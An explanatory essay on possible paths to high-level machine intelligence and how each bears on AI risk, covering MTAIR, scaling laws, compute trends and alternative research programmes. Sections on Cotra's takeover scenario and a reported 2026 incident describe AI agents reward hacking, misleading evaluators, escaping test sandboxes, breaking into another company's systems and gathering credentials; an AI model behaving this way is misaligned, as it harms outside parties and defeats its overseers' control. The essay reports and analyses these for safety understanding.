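# Paths to High-Level Machine Intelligence, Analogies from Other Fields, and Uncertainty about AI Risk

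## What high-level machine intelligence is and why the path to it matters

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that, singly or together, can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that humans do, or can quickly learn to do it. Some researchers expect the first such machines to come from larger versions of present systems, others from a method that nobody has found yet, and others from copying the brain. The path matters because it affects when the machines arrive, how fast they improve afterwards and how they work inside, and the risk from advanced AI depends on all three. Anyone who estimates that risk therefore makes assumptions about the path, often without saying so. Some of the evidence comes from present systems, and much of the rest consists of analogies with evolution, the brain, earlier inventions and the engineering of safe machines.

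The definition comes from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, a group of researchers who made the most explicit chart of these arguments so far. Their summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), starts with basic assumptions about intelligence, then covers the possible routes to HLMI and the ways humans might lose control of it.

### What the definition includes

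"Information-processing" excludes the manual part of a job, so HLMI would have to plan a building site but not lay the bricks. The definition is still demanding, because managers, scientists and company founders deal with physical and social situations that no one can script in advance. "Singly or together" means that a group of specialised programs could qualify even if none of them could do all the work alone. Under the clause about learning, a machine that knows no tax law today could also qualify if it could learn it faster than a trainee.

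The MTAIR team chose the term HLMI because the more familiar terms carry assumptions that not everyone accepts. "Human-level" suggests a single scale of intelligence with humanity at one mark on it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues instead that an AI system may surpass people in one field, fall below them in another, and make errors in its best field that few humans would make. There is no moment when such a system is at human level. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) suggests that general intelligence is one definite thing, yet people who use the term disagree about whether AGI already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who hold that present systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Their claim could be true without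 HLMI existing, since HLMI requires competence at nearly all the mental work people do for a living. "Transformative AI" refers to the machines' effect on the world, so it relies on a theory of how economies respond to them.

The term HLMI is also somewhat imprecise, because "almost all" has no number attached. Someone who reads it as 90% of tasks may expect HLMI years before someone who reads it as 99%.

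### How present systems are made

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions built from many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, with connections of adjustable strength between them. Training sets those strengths. A program gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts each strength slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Deep learning uses neural networks whose units are arranged in many layers. Engineers write the training procedure but not the rules the network ends up following, and those rules are hard to work out from the trained strengths. The amount of calculation used to train or run a system is called its compute. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

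Developers usually train a large system in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict large amounts of existing data, mostly human text, and so picks up much of what people have written down. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network acts, and training strengthens whatever led to reward. RL is prone to reward hacking, in which the system obtains the reward in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a system rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests.

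Alignment is the task of making a system pursue the aims its developers intend. Alignment failure here means that the system pursues other aims and nobody corrects the fault in time. Whether there is time depends partly on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The speed and smoothness of a takeoff can vary separately, since ability could climb steeply without a sudden jump.

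### Seven paths

A path is a technical way in which HLMI might first be built. MTAIR lists seven.

- Evolutionary algorithms generate many candidate programs, keep those that do best on a test, vary them and repeat, perhaps inside a simulated world.
- Deep learning with ordinary advances keeps to large networks that start nearly blank and learn by small corrections, as present systems do.
- Statistical-symbolic hybrids join such networks to rules and symbols that people design by hand.
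- Cognitive-science approaches take their plan from what psychologists know about how people, and children in particular, think and learn.
- Whole brain emulation runs a model of a scanned brain on a computer, in enough detail that it behaves like the original.
- Neuromorphic systems borrow low-level parts of the brain, such as realistic model neurons, without assembling them into a humanlike mind.
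- "Other methods" keeps a place for whatever nobody has yet proposed.

The categories overlap. A language model that uses a calculator or a proof checker combines a neural network with hand-written symbolic software, so it could count equally well as deep learning or as a hybrid.

In MTAIR's scheme, most paths succeed once both the hardware and the software exist (emulation also has to overcome legal and social resistance), and HLMI arrives on the date of the earliest success. Adding a path can therefore only bring the expected date forward. The team worried that taking the earliest of several uncertain dates tends to select an estimate that is too early. Taking the latest of the dates for a path's requirements produces the opposite error, and the team did not know which error was larger.

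In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave a shorter list of paths: neuromorphic AI, a mathematical approach from first principles, brute computational force (his example was genetic algorithms), whole brain emulation, and an indirect route in which people first improve human cognition and the smarter people then build the machines. He did not list scaled-up deep learning, the path that MTAIR treated most intricately seven years later. The closest he came to describing it was his remark that massive hardware could to some extent replace mathematical insight.

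Bostrom ranked the paths by how well the builders would understand what they had built. For that reason, he preferred the mathematical approach to the neuromorphic one, comparing the first to working out exam answers oneself and the second to copying a classmate's. He thought brute force was undesirable because it could succeed without understanding. His ranking concerns safety, not which path is most likely to come first.

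### From path to alignment failure

The path to HLMI affects the risk of alignment failure through timing as well as understanding, because the arrival date determines how long safety researchers have to work. If larger networks are enough, the date depends mainly on how fast money and chips accumulate, which can be projected at least roughly. If HLMI requires an idea that nobody has had, the date is uncertain, and most people who hold this view expect a longer wait. A longer wait would not necessarily be more useful, since ten years of learning to inspect neural networks would help little if the first HLMI turned out to be an emulated brain.

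The path also affects how fast ability grows once HLMI exists, and so how long developers have to correct a fault. Suppose they need six months to notice a fault, understand it and retrain the system. If ability, however measured, doubles every two years, the system will be about a fifth more able after those six months. If ability doubles every month, it will be 64 times more able, and the repair may no longer work. MTAIR separates two ways of avoiding misaligned HLMI: aligning it before it arrives, and correcting course along the way. A fast takeoff leaves little time for the second. If compute limits progress on a path, one would expect ability to grow roughly in step with compute. If a single missing insight limits progress, ability might jump when someone finds it, because the compute accumulated in the meantime would already be available.

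The path also determines what kind of system results, and therefore what faults it is likely to have and whether anyone can see them. A network trained by RL may have learned to pursue the reward rather than the purpose behind it, and nobody can tell which by looking at its millions or billions of connection strengths. A hybrid does some of its reasoning in symbols that an engineer can read, but its network is as opaque as any other. An emulation would start with human motives, for good or ill, and Bostrom expected the first attempts to produce a distorted mind rather than a faithful copy. He hoped the mathematical approach would yield theorems about how the system would behave, which nobody can expect for a program produced by simulated evolution. A method for catching one of these faults may be useless against another, so in MTAIR the choice of safety research depends on the path.

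The date, the speed and the kind of system do not vary independently. A crux is a question whose answer would change which position a person holds, and the MTAIR team concluded that one crux underlies many of the others: whether the next small gain in a system's general ability, the marginal intelligence improvement, is easy or hard near human level. If it is easy, most of the paths are more likely to work, and a rapid takeoff is also more likely. Someone who becomes convinced of this should expect HLMI sooner and faster growth afterwards, both of which leave less time for safety work. People who agree about everything else can therefore differ widely in their estimates of risk because of this one question.

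### Two uses of analogy

No one can test that crux directly at the level of HLMI, so people argue from other cases in two ways that need different support.

One way to use past cases is to treat them as a base rate. If most ambitious technical projects took decades, HLMI probably will too. This needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a frequency. The class must include failures as well as successes and have enough members for the frequency to be informative, and there should be no known feature that sets the new case apart. It also helps to choose the class before working out what it implies. The choice is hard enough that *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the MTAIR post on gathering expert opinion, lists it among the uncertainties that any number from the model should reflect.

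The other way is to claim that the same mechanism is at work in both cases. For example, one might argue that because natural selection gave humans many desires besides the desire for offspring, training will give machines aims besides the one their trainers reward. A single case can be enough, but the argument has to identify what produced the result in the old case, show that the same cause operates in the new one, and show that no difference between the two interferes.

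Someone who wanted a base rate for how long engineers take to match a natural ability might count powered flight as one case. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. If the effort began with George Cayley's fixed-wing design of 1799, it took 104 years, a crude rate of about 1% a year. If it began with Otto Lilienthal's first glides in 1891, it took 12 years, or about 8% a year. The choice of starting date changes the rate more than eightfold. Counting only successes like flight would also make the rate too high, so the reference class should include natural abilities that engineers have tried to match but have not matched.

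The comparison works better as a claim about mechanism, though only in part. A bird and an aeroplane stay up for the same reason: the wing pushes air down and the air pushes the wing up. Engineers could therefore copy the curved wing from birds. But flapping did not carry over, because a bird's wings supply both lift and thrust, while an aeroplane gets its thrust from a propeller or a jet and holds its wings still. The builders of flapping machines were right that birds fly by flapping, but wrong to think this was the part to copy. MTAIR's method of combining analogies separates two questions: first, whether a claim about the brain or evolution is true, and then how much it bears on machines.

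Birds also proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and the brain proves that general intelligence is possible. People who disagree about everything above agree on this, but it doesn't establish when high-level machine intelligence will be built or what design it will use.

### The MTAIR project and what became of it

MTAIR began from a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew in 2019 to map the disputed hypotheses about AI risk and the links between them. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander then led a larger team that extended the map and rebuilt it in Analytica, a program for visual decision models. The team's first-year funding came through the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Each node in the model is a hypothesis or a quantity. An arrow from one node to another means information about the first changes the probability of the second, whether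 or not the first causes it. The arrows cannot form loops, so the model handles feedback poorly, such as early AI speeding up the economy that pays for later AI.

The team published the map in 2021 as a series of eight posts titled *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. The team also planned to gather probabilities from experts and run the model many times with values drawn from those probabilities, but had not finished this work when the posts appeared. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last of the eight, reports that the team had tried its methods internally but not yet on outside experts. The team had begun with a card-sorting exercise, in which a participant groups terms from AI safety and explains the grouping, because asking for the date of HLMI is pointless if respondents mean different things by the term.

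A later thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, aimed to use language models for the mapping. Its chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* estimates that the manual work took 200 to 400 expert-hours for each argument, and notes that the finished models went out of date and took a lot of work to revise. According to the chapter, MTAIR also included structured expert interviews and an analysis of which inputs mattered most, which is more than the project's own researchers had claimed in 2021.

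A working numerical model did appear under the project's name, in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023). Its structure comes from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who breaks the risk into six propositions and multiplies their probabilities. Carlsmith's propositions concern systems that have advanced capabilities, can plan and are aware of their strategic position, which is a different kind of AI from HLMI. According to a comment under *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, participants in a workshop on the model warned against applying probabilities estimated for one kind of AI to another. They noted that researchers disagree even about the order in which these kinds will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that Carlsmith's systems will probably come before transformative AI and perhaps before AGI, while Matthew Barnett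 expects AGI before transformative AI, with Carlsmith's systems somewhere between.

None of the six inputs specifies the path by which the systems arise. A user who thinks the path matters has to express that belief indirectly, through the probability that such systems become feasible by a given date and the probability that they are hard to align.

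## The view that current methods, scaled up, are enough

Many researchers and executives at the leading AI companies think HLMI could come from deep learning much as it exists now, given more compute, more data and steadily improving algorithms. Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), is based on this expectation. It defines "current methods" broadly, to include any system that gets its abilities by spending large amounts of compute on learning and search, even if the system also calls outside tools or runs inside other software. The definition excludes systems that learn very little and emulated people.

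### Why more compute has kept winning

The historical argument for this view comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He explained that available compute hardly changes during a research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period, compute becomes far cheaper, but programs full of hand-written knowledge are often too complicated to benefit, and simpler programs overtake them.

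Sutton gave four examples. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In computer vision, neural networks that learn their own features replaced earlier hand-designed detectors for edges and simple shapes.

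This is a weak base rate because Sutton picked fields where the pattern held and did not count any where it failed. All four also have results that are easy to score. The mechanism is more persuasive. As long as compute keeps getting cheaper, methods that can make use of more of it have an advantage. But this advantage applies to a broad class of methods. The hidden Markov models that won in speech recognition eventually lost to deep learning, which used even more computation. Someone can accept everything in the essay and still expect a better learner to replace today's neural networks.

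### The scaling laws

Scaling laws are equations that relate the size of a training run to how well the resulting network predicts. A language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average, over many tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. As Shah and colleagues recount, Hestness and others found in 2017 that loss falls smoothly with more data and larger networks, and Kaplan and others extended the finding in 2020 over six orders of magnitude. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the version that became standard:

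L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (adjustable connection strengths) in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and infinite data, because text is not fully predictable.

For a network with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the two fractions are 0.083 and 0.163, so the loss is about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the fractions shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss is about 1.81. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so it rises a hundredfold, from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP. This halves the part of the loss above the floor and raises the typical probability on the correct token from about 14% to 16%, with 18% as the ceiling. Enlarging the network tenfold without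 more text would only have reduced the loss to 1.89, which is why developers increase both together.

The scaling law is regular, but gains take a lot of compute, and people who disagree about scaling tend to emphasise one fact or the other. The law also predicts loss, which is only loosely linked to useful ability. No one knows what loss, if any, corresponds to being able to run a company. Shah and colleagues cite work by Owen, who extrapolated average scores on broad tests across a tenfold increase in compute with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and others were much more accurate, predicting an average over 17 tasks to within one point from runs with a twentieth of the compute. Scores on single tasks are often less predictable.

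### Hardware, data and algorithms

In MTAIR's model, scaling up current methods leads to high-level machine intelligence on the first date when a project has both enough hardware and suitable data, given the algorithms available by then. The compute a project can afford is its budget divided by the price of compute. There are several rough estimates of how much it needs, some based on the brain or evolution, and algorithmic progress reduces that amount each year.

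Shah and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, while mobile phone adoption, at its fastest, doubled each year. They rely on a study in which Sevilla and others examined electric power, chip supply, data and the minimum time a calculation takes to pass through a large network, and concluded that none of these would stop the growth before 2030. The largest run would then use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about ten thousand times the compute of GPT-4. It would need data centres drawing between one and five gigawatts, and the whole programme would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Whether anyone spends that much depends on how useful the models built along the way turn out to be.

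Algorithms have improved nearly as fast. According to an analysis by Ho and others, cited by Shah and colleagues, the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.8 a year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in actual compute, this multiplies effective compute by about 11 a year, or by nearly 200,000 over five years if both trends hold.

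Multiplying the two trends is reliable only if they are independent, and MTAIR treats this as an open question because hardware progress may be the main cause of algorithmic progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes roughly that position in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way to larger systems, because researchers with more compute tend to find more of them. If he is right, a shortage of chips or money would slow both trends.

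Data is the condition people disagree about most. MTAIR's "hard paths hypothesis" holds that few environments or datasets straightforwardly select for general intelligence. Sevilla's team estimated how much data there will be, but the hypothesis is about the kind of data. Human text contains finished reports far more often than the months of failed attempts behind them, and a system trained on reports may not learn how to do the work. The MTAIR team considered the hypothesis less likely if marginal intelligence improvements are easy near human level, so that crux matters here too.

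Shah and colleagues add reasons to think that no rival will displace deep learning soon. Companies have bought hardware for it, a generation of engineers has trained in it, and no alternative is close to competitive. These are good reasons to expect deep learning to stay dominant, but they are weak evidence about whether it can reach HLMI, since an industry can remain committed to a method that is nearing its limits. Shah and colleagues also concede that the incentive to look for something cheaper grows as training runs become more expensive.

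### From predicting text to solving problems

Pretraining alone produces a system that continues text. If it is given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because both occur in its training data. Developers first used RL to turn such systems into assistants. People compared or rated the systems' answers, and training made highly rated answers more likely.

RL now also teaches systems to reason. The system attempts a mathematics problem many times, writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before each answer. A program checks the answers and rewards the correct ones. Over many problems, the system learns to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Pretraining makes this possible, since an untrained network would almost never reach a correct answer for training to reinforce. According to Pachocki, results from the middle of 2023 gave OpenAI confidence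 that the method would scale. A system trained this way can also improve its answers by thinking for longer, so developers can use additional compute after training as well as during it.

This partly relaxes the condition on data. Because the system generates its own training material, the limit shifts from the amount of text people have written to the number of tasks they can supply with a reliable way to grade the results.

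FrontierMath shows how far the combination has gone. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built it to test difficult mathematics with answers that a program can check. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best system scored about 5% on the 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

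The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is a corrected edition with 43 problems, issued in June 2026 after Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the early failures may have been faults in the test. But the correction cannot explain much of the rise, because 97.6% on 43 problems means 42 correct answers, and 42 out of 50 would still be 84%.

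The result is strong evidence against the view that present methods cannot handle hard, unfamiliar reasoning. It is weaker evidence about HLMI, because mathematics with checkable answers is the kind of work that RL improves most. Pachocki acknowledges that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Much paid work depends on abilities that are hard to quantify. For example, a manager may not learn for years whether a decision was good, and even then people may disagree.

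### The hopeful case for alignment

People who accept everything above can still disagree completely about whether the resulting machines would be aligned. One part of the hopeful case is that systems trained on human text start out with human concepts. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an attempt by two outsiders to reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning, quotes Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher, on how the problem changed. A few years earlier, the likely route to AGI seemed to be training agents from scratch with RL in games and simulated worlds. Those agents would have pursued scores and known almost nothing about people, so their developers would have had to teach them what humans care about. Language models start with much of that knowledge and have no strong aims of their own.

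Another reason for hope is that such systems reason in words people can read. Pachocki says OpenAI rewards the outcome of a chain of thought but leaves the chain itself unsupervised. Training that never penalises bad thoughts creates no direct incentive to hide them, and a monitor can read the chain. This only works for reasoning the system has to write down.

The hopeful case also depends on progress being gradual. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) says the company used to regard AGI as a single moment when toy systems would give way to world-changing ones. On that view, withholding GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, made sense as practice. The company now regards AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to release the current one and learn from what goes wrong. It also wants safety methods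 that improve as the models do, and overlapping safeguards, so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. But it is cautious about assuming "alignment by default", because lessons from one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

Google DeepMind's plan is more precise about what it takes for granted. Shah and colleagues list five assumptions:

- Current methods will remain the main source of progress for the foreseeable future, so safety techniques should fit into the way developers train systems now.
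- Ability will not stop at the level of the best humans. People will therefore need help from AI systems to supervise other AI systems.
- The date is very uncertain, and 2030 is plausible for a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The safeguards must be ready to use at short notice.
- Progress may accelerate once AI systems do much of the research.
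- General ability will not jump far ahead of its inputs, which are compute, data and research effort.

The last two assumptions are compatible because one is about progress over time and the other is about progress relative to inputs. If automated researchers did ten years of work in one year, ability could rise very quickly that year without any jump relative to the work done.

The paper uses a model from growth economics to judge whether such acceleration is plausible. In the model, the growth rate of AI software efficiency, A, is proportional to I^λ × A^(−β), where I is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before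 if the ratio λ/β is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. The best data come from computer chess, where Erdil and others estimated the ratio at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. With β equal to 1, that would make each doubling take about an eighth longer than the last. Their estimates for other kinds of software had a median above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out experiments, which use scarce compute, so it may overestimate growth.

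This view depends mostly on the assumption that progress will be gradual, which would let developers test their methods as they go. Shah and colleagues say that if a single step took the world from chatbots to machines that made all human work obsolete, they would very likely have missed some major problem. They accept small surprises, provided these are rare and confined to narrow skills. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects that OpenAI's version of the assumption is far too strong. He believes that AI has already gone through several sudden phase changes, and that some current trends in how systems behave would reverse once the systems became capable enough. Such reversals could happen even if capabilities improved smoothly.

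Both companies plan for the possibility that their methods will fail. In case its attempt to align an AI system doesn't work, DeepMind also plans to treat the system as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and constant monitoring.

### The worried case

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, started from the same technical expectation in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). She concluded that an AI takeover was more likely than not if three assumptions held. The first is that pretrained networks become able to do frontier science when trained further with human feedback on many kinds of task. The second is that companies build the most powerful systems they can without pausing. The third is that these companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra thought the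 first assumption plausible and adopted the other two to find out what would happen without special effort.

Her argument follows an imaginary company, Magma, and its model, Alex.

1. In the laboratory, Magma trains Alex to perform well on a great variety of difficult tasks and to behave safely, as far as the human evaluators can tell.
2. The training makes Alex a creative planner whose understanding of the world carries over to new problems. Magma wants this, since it makes Alex useful.
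3. Alex also comes to understand its own situation: that it is a trained model, how it receives reward, and how the people who evaluate it think.
4. Evaluators make systematic mistakes, so in some cases a misleading answer earns more reward than an honest one. Training strengthens whatever earned the reward. Alex therefore learns to look safe wherever anyone would notice a lapse, and to mislead people where that pays. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".
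5. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research, and people soon lose track of the details. Taking control now serves Alex better than pleasing the evaluators, whether it wants reward or something else, because control would secure either one permanently.

If people caught Alex making an early attempt to take control, Magma would naturally penalise the attempt. Cotra expects the penalty to make Alex more patient, which would also remove the warning signs.

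The argument uses Leike's point against his conclusion. Knowledge of what humans value is also knowledge of what they will approve of and what they will overlook, and step 4 requires that knowledge. Training on results rewards a system for knowing people's values whether or not it shares them.

The step from 4 to 5 is the most open to doubt. A system could learn to exploit grading mistakes without caring about anything that happens after the task ends, but step 5 requires Alex to have aims that extend beyond the task. Cotra assumes that Alex can plan for open-ended, long-term goals, because Magma would try to train that ability, but being able to pursue a long-term plan does not by itself give Alex a reason to adopt one. She also simplified the story on purpose. She mainly expected slower progress, with many specialised models learning mostly through real-world use.

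### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in computer environments that were meant to be isolated. Agents running on these models got around the isolation, communicated through channels they were not meant to use, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. These facts and their explanation come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of its August 26 technical report.

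OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main cause of the intrusion. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and looked for answers elsewhere. Of the tasks they discussed on an improvised message board, 93% were among those 198. Many agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating, but continued the intrusion because they mistakenly believed the grading program would also check how they had found it.

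OpenAI also commissioned an outside analysis from METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the analysis is 91 pages long and covers only the events of July 7 to 13. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

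This closely matches the middle of Cotra's argument. The agents reasoned about how their evaluators would grade them, and some went ahead after noting that their actions were probably unauthorised. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced them. This is the mechanism of step 4, though the agents were trying to meet a program's criteria rather than win a person's approval.

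There is much less evidence for step 5. Some agents abandoned their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group, which is at least a small case of seeking power as a means. But nothing in OpenAI's summary suggests a lasting aim beyond the tests. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent was not trying to break things and behaved somewhat cautiously.

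The results for the hopeful case are mixed on each point. The agents retained some of what they had been taught, and Pachocki notes that they refrained from manipulating people to gain access. They did not show the same restraint with other people's computers. Investigators used the agents' written reasoning to reconstruct what they had been trying to do, which would have been far harder if the agents had not written it out. But nobody read the relevant parts in time to prevent the attack.

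Gradual progress gave OpenAI a chance to correct the fault, and the company missed it. An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12. A team inside OpenAI noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these were. They closed some of the gaps and restarted the tests, and the agents found new ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. The hopeful argument assumes that people will respond to small failures before large ones occur. Here, about ten weeks passed between the first message and the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity.

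The company responded by isolating the model, delaying its largest RL runs and tightening its safeguards. The damage was limited, so it is fair to call this a correction, but it came after the agents had broken into another company.

### Astra and the decline of readable reasoning

Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is significantly better aligned than the model before it. He also says OpenAI's evaluations show that the company can rely less and less on reading the chain of thought in models of this class. One cause is that, as people now use them, these models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so training affects text they had meant to leave alone. The models are also getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and stronger pretraining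 lets them do more without writing anything down.

Two of these causes are gains in ability, which is a problem for the hopeful case because it suggests that readable reasoning may fade as scaling succeeds, unless researchers find a way to preserve it. Pachocki thinks they might, for example by training monitors that also read the network's internal activity. For now, he expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit general progress.

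Pachocki's essay shows that someone can believe in scaling and still worry about alignment. He expects the next few years to bring advances at least as large as those since 2023, with AI systems doing more and more of their own development. But he writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

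Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The agents in July had also failed to stay within scope. This time OpenAI found the fault before release and acted on it, as the hopeful case requires. But Astra was the successor to a model that OpenAI considered a clear improvement in alignment, so progress on one version had not carried over reliably to the next.

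## The view that a missing method must still be found

Several prominent researchers think that scaling up current systems will not lead to HLMI, because those systems lack something that more compute and text cannot supply. They disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun thinks AI needs a model of how the world behaves. Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and David Silver think it must learn continually from its own experience. Gary Marcus wants to add symbolic structure to neural networks, and François Chollet wants systems that can acquire a new skill from very few examples. These proposals are compatible, so the first HLMI might use all of them, though it might also use none.

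### LeCun's world model

LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in talks in 2023 that language models tend to make errors in long answers because they write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. An error rate of 1% would leave 37% of 100-token answers correct, but fewer than 1% of 500-token answers. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. Language models have since learned through RL to detect mistakes and start again, so the formula no longer describes them well.

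LeCun's broader objection does not depend on the formula. Animals and small children learn how objects behave mostly by watching and acting, and people rarely write this knowledge down. A language model learns what a person would write next, which is different from learning what would happen next. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he therefore proposed a machine built around a world model, a component that predicts the consequences of actions.

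In a later talk, LeCun (2023) divided the machine into six modules. Suppose it controls a robot that has to carry a glass of water across a room. A perception module estimates the state of the room, and the world model predicts how that state would change under different movements. A cost module rates how bad each predicted state is, giving a spill a higher cost than a slow walk. An actor searches for the sequence of movements with the lowest total cost. A short-term memory stores states and costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task. After the first movement, the robot looks again and makes a new plan.

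The world model is the hardest part to build. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel uses much of its capacity on details that do not matter for planning, such as the movement of leaves. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In a JEPA, an encoder network converts each observation into a list of numbers called a representation. Another network learns to predict the next representation from the current one and the action taken in between. Training can fail if the encoder produces the same numbers for every scene, because the predictions are then perfect but useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, explains that researchers prevent this by also training the representations to carry as much information as possible.

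According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, researchers have demonstrated JEPA on images, video and robotic planning. But *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes JEPA's ability to support planning as limited. A planner looks for actions whose predicted result has a representation close to that of the goal. One difficulty is that two positions on opposite sides of a wall may have similar representations even though the route between them is long. Destrade and colleagues trained the representations so that the distance between two states approximates how long it takes to get from one to the other. This significantly improved planning on simple control tasks, which are still very far from an engineer's or a manager's job.

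### Silver and Sutton's learning from experience

Silver, who led the team behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, made the case with Sutton in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that human data limits how capable a system can become, because text cannot contain discoveries that people have not yet made. And if people rate a system's ideas before anyone has tried them, training cannot favour ideas whose value the raters cannot recognise.

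Silver and Sutton want agents that act in one continuous stream of experience, over months or years, rather than in short, separate conversations. Rewards would come mainly from measured results. For example, if a user asked a health assistant to improve their fitness, a network would turn the request into a reward calculated from heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's later feedback would adjust that network.

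Their best example of what experience can do is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. But a proof checker responds almost at once, while a drug trial takes years. Experience is easy to get in large amounts only in some fields, and much the same is true of useful training data.

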